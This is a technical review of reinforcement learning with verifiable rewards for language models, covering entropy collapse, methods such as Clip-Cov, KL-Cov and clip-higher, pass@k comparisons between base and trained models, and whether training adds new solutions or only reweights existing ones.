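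These results are consistent because the derivation has two steps. The first calculates how entropy responds to a given small change in the scores. It follows from the softmax alone, and Yu and colleagues' measurements confirm that it works even for the changes between two checkpoints. The second predicts the change in the scores from the advantages, but batch averages, shared weights and the optimizer introduce errors. The formula therefore describes the change in entropy reliably once the new scores are known, but it predicts the effect of the next training update poorly.

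### A narrow surplus

Despite these errors, the batch version of the covariance is what Cui and colleagues use to decide which tokens to restrain. For token $i$ in a batch it is

$$\text{Cov}_i = \big(\log p_i - \overline{\log p}\big)\big(\hat{A}_i - \overline{\hat{A}}\big)$$

where the bars are averages over all tokens in the batch. They report its distribution for Qwen2.5-7B at the first training step. Multiplying each group's mean by its share of the tokens gives its contribution to the overall average.

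| Tokens, ranked by covariance | Mean covariance | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 | 0.001 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 | 0.006 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 | 0.028 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 | 0.070 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| All | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Cui and colleagues read this as a small group of outliers triggering the collapse, but the right-hand column suggests a close balance between two large opposing sums. The top half of the tokens contributes +0.076, so the bottom half must contribute about −0.073, and the overall average is the small difference. Removing the top 0.2% of tokens would make that average negative. This helps explain why restraining between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 tokens could change the course of entropy in their experiments.

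The outliers, with covariances far above 1, are also mostly rare tokens that training is about to make rarer. A likely token in a correct answer can't have a very high covariance, because its log-probability can't exceed zero. With a batch average log-probability of −0.37 and an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, its covariance is at most about 0.98. An unlikely token in a wrong answer can have a much higher covariance, such as about 2.5 at a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of −0.58.

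Yu and colleagues' measurements point the same way. They ranked tokens by covariance separately within correct and wrong answers. In correct answers, the top 1% held about 5% to 13% of the total positive covariance. In wrong answers it held 70% to 93%. (These ranges leave out one failed run and one method for which tied values made the top 1% impossible to isolate.)

Another experiment seems to show the opposite. When Jin and colleagues trained a model only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, entropy ended at 0.015 nats. When they trained another only on tokens with negative or zero advantages, it ended at 0.884 nats. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast. Jin and colleagues conclude that rewarded tokens are the main cause of collapse, because the sampler mostly draws likely tokens and rewarding those sharpens the distribution.

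That explanation is incomplete, because rarely drawn tokens have larger effects that offset this on average. Rewarding only correct answers should push the scores in the same average direction as penalizing only wrong ones, because the two advantages differ only by a scale factor and a constant, and the constant has no average effect. Clipping may explain part of the difference. A run with only positive advantages can hit only the upper limit, which lowers entropy, while a run with only negative advantages can hit only the lower limit, which raises it. Repeating both runs with one update per batch would test this, because clipping can't act until an earlier update on the same batch has changed the probabilities.

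### Ways of holding entropy up

The oldest remedy adds an entropy bonus, $\alpha\mathcal{H}$, to the quantity that training maximizes. Cui and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$. The bonus had little effect at 0.0001 and 0.001, and entropy exploded at 0.01. At 0.005 entropy stayed stable, but accuracy was no better than with the other settings. A KL penalty toward a reference model also stabilized entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

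Jin and colleagues had more success changing the entropy bonus's coefficient during training. They raised it by a fixed amount whenever entropy was below a target, lowered it otherwise, and switched the bonus off while entropy was above the target. With the target set to the pretrained model's entropy of 0.366 nats, entropy dropped, recovered and then fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus. A model can therefore improve a great deal without losing its initial entropy, contrary to the curve from the unmodified runs.

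Clip-higher, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in one batch, is simpler but doesn't aim for any particular level. Cui and colleagues' two methods act on the high-covariance tokens instead:

- Clip-Cov picks tokens at random from those with a covariance between 1 and 5 and drops them from the update. It drops 0.02% of all tokens.
- KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest covariance (0.2% of them for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one) and penalizes any movement away from the model that wrote the batch.

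Cui and colleagues compared both with ordinary GRPO and with clip-higher. For Qwen2.5-32B, they report:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8% | 16.2% | 84.2% | 45.8% |
| Clip-higher | 35.6% | 22.3% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 22.7% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 36.8% | 30.8% | 84.6% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level where GRPO's flattened out, and answers grew longer. But on AIME 2024, clip-higher raised the score by 13.8 points, close to KL-Cov's 15 and more than Clip-Cov's gain. Clip-higher's average is lower mainly because it lost seven points on MATH-500. Cui and colleagues found that clip-higher helped early in training but later became unstable, and accuracy leveled off and then declined.

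Entropy-shaped advantages, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, add a term to each token's advantage that grows with the entropy at its position, to encourage exploratory reasoning. Hao and colleagues found, however, that once entropy had begun to fall, it collapsed faster with this method than under GRPO. Their explanation is that entropy changes most at uncertain positions, and a larger advantage amplifies the change in either direction. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the method also ended with slightly lower entropy than GRPO (0.017 against 0.018 nats).

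Four studies have now compared several of these methods. The table gives the change in average accuracy relative to GRPO, in percentage points.

| Study and base model | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov | Entropy-shaped advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.2 | +1.8 | +2.0 | |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | +1.4 | +4.5 | +6.4 | |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
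| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | | −1.7 | | −1.9 |
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | −0.1 (DAPO) | +3.3 | −1.1 | |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | +1.8 (DAPO) | −3.1 | +4.0 | |

No method beats GRPO in every row where it appears. The largest gains come from the 32-billion-parameter model, and none of the other three studies trained a model that large. Cui and colleagues suggest that exploration can uncover more potential in a bigger model, which is plausible but rests on one run per method. The smaller differences are hard to tell from noise. In Yu and colleagues' results, AIME 2024 has 30 problems, each attempted once, and counts for a fifth of the average, so a single problem moves the average by 0.7 points.

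New methods also tend to do best in their developers' own tests. STEER, by Hao and colleagues, gives a token less weight the more its update is likely to raise or lower entropy. It scored highest in both of their comparisons, beating GRPO by 4.4 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 2.3 on Qwen2.5-14B. Jin and colleagues' method adjusts the weight of rewarded tokens to keep entropy near 0.2 nats, and it had the highest mathematics average in their own comparison.

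As a control for Clip-Cov, Jin and colleagues dropped the same share of tokens but chose them at random from those with positive advantages. Entropy ended at 0.058 nats with random selection, well below Clip-Cov's 0.209, so choosing tokens by covariance helps preserve entropy. Average accuracy was nearly identical, at 44.9% and 45.0%.

### Does higher entropy make a better model?

These runs also let us compare entropy and accuracy across recipes instead of within a run. Jin and colleagues trained the same base model on the same data each time, with four updates per batch except where the table lists a different number. Accuracy is the average over five sets of mathematics problems.

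| Training | Final policy entropy (nats) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.366 | 20.4% |
| Positive and zero advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Entropy-shaped advantages | 0.017 | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| GRPO without clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% |
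| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Negative and zero advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% |

Final entropy varies by a factor of about 60, while the trained models' accuracy stays within a 3.2-point range. The runs with the lowest and the highest entropy have the two lowest scores. The entropy and accuracy figures for a run may come from different checkpoints, because Jin and colleagues took entropy from the last step but scored the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that more entropy is better, or that less is.

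Results on individual benchmarks are also inconsistent. Entropy and accuracy on LiveCodeBench had a rank correlation of −0.89 during training, even though the model trained only on mathematics. On instruction following, the correlation was +0.63 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and −0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Yu and colleagues tested whether entropy predicts accuracy across methods and found no consistent relationship. GTPO, a variant of GRPO that restrains growth in entropy, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. Its MATH-500 accuracy was still 61.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 71.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. The gap was larger when the models had many attempts at each problem. Clip-Cov did best on the smaller model and finished with some of the lowest entropy.

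The Clip-Cov run on the larger model failed. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. The model had begun to write until it hit the length limit, and the share of answers with a boxed result dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. When nearly every answer is wrong, the advantages in most groups are all zero, so there is little to learn from, and Clip-Cov restrained no tokens in most of these updates. The figures in the earlier comparison come from before the failure. Yu and colleagues ran each method once per model size, for a single pass over 8,000 problems, and trained only small LoRA adapters, so the collapse may be specific to their setup. Still, it shows that a method for preserving entropy doesn't guarantee a stable run.

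In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin flip, which carry no information about whether an answer is correct. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy on MATH-500 sometimes improved in both cases, but more often without clipping. When they trained the same model with random rewards on harder AIME problems, accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving. They conclude that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal relationship.

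The random-reward runs by Chen and colleagues show that a model can gain accuracy whether entropy rises or falls, but they don't show that entropy is irrelevant when rewards carry information. A model can't learn from random rewards which new approaches work, so the experiment excludes the main expected benefit of exploration. Clipping also affects more than entropy. When Chen and colleagues turned it off for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before exploding gradients ruined the run. There is evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included MATH-500 problems, which makes gains on that benchmark harder to interpret, although Chen and colleagues argue that this can't explain their results.

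The strongest evidence that entropy has a causal effect on accuracy is still the 32-billion-parameter comparison, where all three interventions raised both entropy and AIME accuracy. But the interventions also changed which tokens the model learned from, and Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the resulting accuracy. Entropy probably needs to stay above some minimum, because a model that always writes the same answer to a problem gets identical rewards and stops learning from it. Above that minimum, what the model is uncertain about seems to matter more than its average entropy, because an average of 0.2 nats can come from uncertainty between different approaches or between synonyms.

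### Why entropy rose in one study and collapsed in another

In experiments on high-entropy tokens, Wang and colleagues found that RLVR raised entropy most at the positions where the base model was already uncertain, whereas Cui and colleagues saw entropy collapse. Both groups trained Qwen base models on mathematics, but Wang and colleagues used DAPO, which raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28, and Cui and colleagues kept the limit at 0.2.

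Jin and colleagues compared runs with the same base model, data and number of updates. Entropy started at 0.366 nats, then fell to 0.018 with the upper limit at 0.2 and rose to 0.539 with the limit at 0.28. More updates per batch sped up both the fall and the rise. Hao and colleagues also found that a higher upper limit could slow or reverse the fall.

The two groups also measured entropy differently. Wang and colleagues grouped positions by how uncertain the base model had been, while Cui and colleagues averaged over everything the model wrote, so entropy could rise at the uncertain positions and still fall on average. The difference in recipes is enough to explain most of the disagreement, though, because average entropy also rose in Jin and colleagues' clip-higher run.

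Clipping doesn't explain the whole fall in entropy. With one update per batch, clipping can't take effect, yet entropy still dropped by two thirds, to 0.118 nats. With four updates and no clipping, it dropped to 0.067 nats, as the theory would suggest. RLVR itself therefore pushes entropy down, at least when likely tokens tend to be the better ones. Particular recipes make entropy collapse to nearly zero within a few hundred steps, especially those that combine a tight upper clipping limit with several updates per batch and nothing to keep entropy up.

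## Repeated sampling: whether training loses or adds solutions

When policy entropy falls, a model's answers become less varied, but the model may or may not have lost correct solutions. To find out, researchers have the base model and the RL model attempt each problem many times, then compare which problems each solves at least once.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $s$ on each attempt,

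$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-s)^k$$

and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. Since $s$ is unknown, researchers sample $n \ge k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 10, the estimate for $k=5$ is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 0.67, and this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average.

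Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose it raises the success rate on one problem from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers it on another from 0.01 to 0. Average pass@1 rises from 0.155 to 0.45, while average pass@256 falls from about 0.96 to 0.5. The base model has the higher average pass@k once k reaches 8. Even if the second problem's success rate drops only to 0.001, average pass@256 still falls to about 0.61.

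Rewarding correct answers doesn't have to cause such losses. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash* that if training could adjust each problem separately and reach a given accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence, it would multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so pass@k could never fall. Real training differs because all problems share the same weights and because correct answers to hard problems seldom appear in a batch. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. In those groups the problem usually contributes nothing to the update, while updates from other problems keep changing the model.

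### Curves that cross

The dispute over whether training loses or adds solutions began in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared released RL models with the models those were trained from, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The mathematics comparisons covered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks from grade-school problems to AIME. Other comparisons covered programming and problems with diagrams. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples.

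The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems, including all 19 that the RL model solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on competition problems, and tested it as training went on.

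| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

The loss of coverage is much smaller than the gain in accuracy, and it took time to appear on MATH-500. Three of the six algorithms tested matched or slightly exceeded the base model on the held-out problems at 256 attempts. The finding that base models always have higher coverage at large $k$ therefore holds for the released models tested, but not for all of the paper's own runs.

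Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

To test whether the RL model's reasoning was already available to the base model, Yue and colleagues computed the base model's perplexity on the RL model's answers. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so low values mean predictable text. The RL model's answers had perplexities similar to those of the base model's own most predictable answers, and they conclude that the base model could already produce these reasoning paths. But this test used only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide an improbable token that decides the answer. In a 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.22, replacing one token with one that the base model gives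 a one-in-a-million probability raises the perplexity only to 1.24.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$. Wu and colleagues compared the methods more closely by training the same base model on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO. At 256 attempts, fine-tuning kept or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four and increased it on the two AIME sets. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and fine-tuning scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%.

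### Guesses, benchmarks and token limits

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. On AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, blind guessing would succeed within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. This could favor the base model, whose answers are more scattered. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest problems each model had solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the RL model. Guessing can't explain the programming results, where code must pass a set of tests. It is a more serious problem in later studies that allow 8,192 attempts on AIME. A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only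 if its reasoning is also correct, and Wu and colleagues note that RLVR looks better by this measure.

The benchmark also limits what a comparison can find. A base model that solves 96.2% of MATH-500 problems within 256 attempts can gain at most 3.8 percentage points from training, though it could lose far more.

A limit on answer length can make the starting model, before RL, look less capable than it is. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with their starting models, all of which already wrote long chains of thought. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from whether the model finished within the limit. On problems where RL had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models scored 44% under that limit and 80% with 64,000 tokens. The RL models scored 68% at the 4,000-token limit.

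### Longer training

Yue and colleagues' runs were short, and critics argued that longer training might find new solutions. The best-known attempt at longer training is ProRL, or prolonged reinforcement learning, which Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced in May 2025. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To keep entropy from collapsing, it combined DAPO's separate clipping limits and group filtering with a KL penalty toward a periodically reset reference model. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL's developers reported lasting gains over the starting model on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others.

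Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, tested two versions of the ProRL model with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem. Across mathematics, science, programming and factual questions, the first version solved 36 problems that its starting model never did, but failed on 163 that the starting model had solved. The second version gained 48 and lost 175. Even two identical models would differ on some problems by chance. If both solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, each has a 23% chance of being the only one to solve it when both are given 8,192 attempts. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance is evidence of a real loss.

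ProRL still made large gains on some puzzles, but the size of the gain depended on the number of attempts. On coloring graphs with 20 vertices, ProRL solved 88% of puzzles on the first attempt, while the starting model solved none. After 1,024 attempts, ProRL had solved 100% and the starting model 41%. After 4,096, the starting model had solved 90%. On BoxNet, a planning task, ProRL was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, with 49% solved compared with 35% for the starting model. On puzzles about family relationships, ProRL solved 84% on the first attempt and the starting model 14%, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved 100% and ProRL 88%.

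Some of ProRL's advantage on these puzzles came from formatting. It had trained on the same collection of puzzles and had learned the answer format that the checker accepted, while the starting model often wrote correct answers in a form the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and converted common formats before scoring, so the remaining gains are harder to attribute to formatting.

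### Problems with no successful attempts

When every attempt at a problem fails, ordinary RLVR cannot learn from that problem directly. But *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that training on easier examples can help a model solve tasks the base model could not.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a model in three rounds. In each round, they sample up to 256 answers per problem, choose problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, fine-tune the model on 20 to 43 solutions written by a teacher model, and then run GRPO. They rely on the teacher's solutions for exploration, rather than trying to control entropy, and use GRPO to make the new methods more reliable.

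Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary RLVR. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed to solve, but lost about 38 that the starting models had solved. Because the method includes imitation, the gain can't be attributed to RL alone. A run with only the teacher's solutions would help separate the effects of imitation and RL.

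The starting scores also look too low. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 15.2% of MATH-500 on one attempt, whereas an older 7-billion-parameter one averaged 94% in Wu and colleagues' tests. Training may therefore have partly taught the models to finish or format their answers. Failing a problem 256 times also doesn't show that it is far beyond the model's ability, since the success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence.

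Synthetic tasks allow a cleaner test because researchers can control what the model has already learned. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses families of programming problems on which the pretrained model failed every one of many attempts. During RL, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model has to succeed at least occasionally before it can improve. Partial credit can also get training started. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) used such a reward for programs that solve scheduling and other optimization problems, with 10% for format, 20% for running without errors and 70% for the quality of the result. The base model's best program out of 64 still fell 28.7% short of the best known solvers, and further sampling helped little.

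 The base model's best program out of 64 still fell 28.7% short of the best known solvers, with little improvement from further sampling.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) examines when such gains appear, using a task that requires combining remembered facts with information in the prompt. The RL model kept its lead over the starting model through 512 attempts when the starting model had learned the two skills separately. A starting model that had already practiced the combined task caught up with the RL model by 32 attempts. The paper presents the first result as evidence that RL created a new capability.

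A lasting gap at 512 attempts can also come from several modest changes. Suppose a solution needs five choices, each with a probability of 0.1. The starting model makes all five once in 100,000 attempts on average, so its pass@512 is about 0.5%. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the model succeeds in about 59% of attempts. Whether such a solution was "already in the base model" depends on the definition of that phrase.

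### Varied tokens, similar answers

A model can become less certain about its next token while its final answers become more alike. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question on five mathematics benchmarks and measured both next-token uncertainty and the variety of final answers. Answer entropy is calculated from the share of samples that give each final answer, so it is zero if all 32 agree.

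| Starting model and RL model | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, ProRL | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AceReason | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 69.2% → 75.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Skywork-OR1 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 69.2% → 74.7% |

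Token entropy rose in the first two pairs, whose training recipes included looser upper clipping, but answer entropy fell in all four pairs. A model's sampled solutions can differ in how they phrase a step or whether they check it and still all reach the same answer. So methods that keep token entropy high don't necessarily keep the answers varied.

Lower answer entropy isn't a loss in itself, because these questions have one correct answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, its answer entropy is 1.97 nats. Raising accuracy to 90% and splitting the remaining 10% equally among the wrong answers lowers the entropy to 0.52 nats. Lower entropy is harmful when the model settles on a wrong answer and stops producing the right one.

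Coverage can also improve without higher token entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced entropy-shaped advantages, reports better pass@k at up to 256 attempts than the same training without the entropy term. It also reports that the method made the model more certain at the tokens that direct its reasoning.

Two correct answers can use different methods, and neither entropy measures this difference. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, by a different group (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to identify the strategy behind each answer, with 16 answers per question for 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 for Qwen3-14B-Base to 2.66 after RL. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, the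 base model compared pairs directly in all 16 answers, while 11 of the RL model's 16 answers used binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of sets of 16 answers.

### Sharpening the base model without training

If RLVR mostly makes likely solutions more likely, sampling differently from the base model might achieve the same. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du try this with the power distribution, which makes the probability of a whole answer $x$ proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$. They use $\alpha = 4$, so an answer that was twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable.

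Lowering the temperature to 1/4 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a model starts an answer with token A 40% of the time and token B 60% of the time. A has only one possible continuation, while B has two equally likely ones, so the three complete answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Sampling at low temperature produces the A answer only 16% of the time, because B is the more likely first token. Sampling from the power distribution produces it 61% of the time, because it is the most likely complete answer.

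Computing the power distribution exactly would require adding up every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the two versions are under the power distribution, corrected for how likely the model was to propose each one.
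4. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block.

The method uses no training and never checks whether an answer is correct. Its single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was close to GRPO's for both Qwen models.

| Base model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
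| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain, and low temperature alone recovered more than half. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling beat GRPO with all three models, although the GRPO training had used only mathematics. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, power sampling also had higher pass@k than GRPO at every $k$ above 1, and matched the base model at large $k$. It generates about nine times as many tokens per answer.

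Power sampling only reweights the base model's answers, keeping their order from most to least likely. Its success shows that the base model's probabilities contain enough information to achieve most of this gain. It doesn't show that GRPO works the same way, because two methods can reach similar averages by solving different problems. The GRPO models were also modest, with answers of about 670 tokens on MATH-500. A DAPO or ProRL model, whose answers run to thousands of tokens, would be a harder test.

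### Large-k comparisons in late 2026

The newest comparisons find losses in some settings and gains in others. In October 2026, the study of reasoning strategies by Cheng and colleagues also reported pass@1024 for Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B, both trained with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, however, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The training set had no BoxNet puzzles, so familiarity with the task can't explain this gain, though it might explain ProRL's. Adding programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

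In their theoretical model, coverage can rise or fall without any new strategy. Training favors strategies that worked on the training problems, and that preference carries over to similar test problems. Coverage rises if a rare but useful strategy becomes more likely, and falls if the test problem needs one that training has suppressed.

Yang finds that RL adds few solutions. He counts a problem as newly reachable if the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, then subtracts the reverse cases. By this measure, newly reachable problems added at most 2.1 points to pass@1 on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, 3.5% held up when he resampled or read the answers. Yang used far fewer attempts than the other studies, but his rechecking shows that chance successes can easily be mistaken for a new ability.

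In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on grade-school problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the knowledge was already in the model. The starting pass@256 does show that the model could already solve most of the problems within 256 attempts, but the 2.4-point rise is a small gain in coverage that their argument doesn't explain.

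*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests how training can both add and lose solutions. It finds that RLVR leaves the model's internal representations largely unchanged and improves easy problems much more than hard ones. Learning hard problems can extend coverage but make the model forget some easy ones. In subjects where the model has been heavily trained, this forgetting hides the gains, while on unfamiliar tasks there is little forgetting and pass@k can rise. A single pass@k score can't separate these effects, so a test of this explanation has to track which problems the model gains and loses.

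## Does the evidence show that training only reweights existing behavior?

The claim that RLVR only reweights what the base model could already do usually rests on three premises:

1. Training changes few of the model's next-token predictions.
2. Where the first choice changes, the new token was already one of the base model's likely candidates.
3. These changed choices account for the gain in accuracy.

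Proponents conclude that training selects among behaviors the base model already had. Akgül and colleagues defend the strongest version, "sparse policy selection". In their account, the base model can already produce the necessary reasoning paths and only has to take the right branch at a few critical points. *Sparse but Critical* also describes training as a targeted adjustment, but it says that the rare cases where training promotes improbable tokens may contribute to the gains. Part of its evidence is that the stronger models promoted such tokens more often.

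The evidence for the premises is uneven. Researchers have found sparse changes by several measures, but runs that improved accuracy more also changed a larger share of predictions. Most of the tokens that became first choices after training were already likely under the base model, with a small minority of exceptions under DAPO. The swap experiments give some support to the claim that these choices account for the gain, but the RL model made the choices in those experiments rather than the base model.

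Even if all three premises were exactly true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because "already had" can mean very different things.

### Three meanings of "already in the base model"

A behavior could already be in the base model in any of these senses:

- It is possible: every token in it has a nonzero probability.
- It is locally plausible: every token in it is among the model's top few candidates at that position.
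- It is reachable: the model produces the whole behavior within a feasible number of samples.

The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a model can in principle produce any text. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a given 100-token solution would turn up about once in $10^{518}$ attempts. When people say that a model already knows how to solve a problem, they mean more than that a correct solution has nonzero probability.

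A formal definition can still use the weak sense. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the problems it would solve at least once under unlimited sampling. Taken literally, that boundary includes every problem with a finite answer, so no training could expand it. But the paper measures whether the model succeeds within 64 attempts, which tests reachability.

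Comparing token predictions tests whether the base model already assigns reasonable probability to each token the trained model picks, while pass@k tests whether the base model can produce a correct solution within k samples. The reweighting argument uses evidence about tokens to draw a conclusion about whole solutions, so it holds only if the base model can reach, by sampling, the solutions whose individual tokens it already rates as likely enough.

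### Likely tokens can add up to an unlikely solution

Suppose a solution depends on 20 choices. At each one, the base model gives the right token a probability of 0.3, provided it has made the earlier choices correctly. The right token could be its second-ranked candidate every time, behind a rival at 0.4. The chance of making all 20 choices correctly is

$$0.3^{20} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-11}$$

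or about 3.5 times in 100 billion attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the chance becomes $0.9^{20}$, about 12%. The calculation doesn't assume that the choices are independent, because each probability already takes the earlier choices into account.

In an answer of 1,000 tokens, this training would have changed the model's first choice for 20 tokens, or 2%. Each new choice would have been among the base model's top five, and inserting those 20 tokens would let the base model solve the problem. All three premises would be true, but the base model would still need about 20 billion attempts for a 50% chance of solving it once.

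A defender of the reweighting view can reply that this counts only one path. Many wordings can express the same strategy, and the base model has to produce only one of them. If a second token with a probability of 0.3 would do equally well at each position, the chance per position doubles to 0.6, and the chance of getting through all 20 rises to about one in 27,000. If instead only five of the 20 choices affect the answer and the rest are between synonyms, the chance of success rises to about one in 400. The base model would then have a 92% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts.

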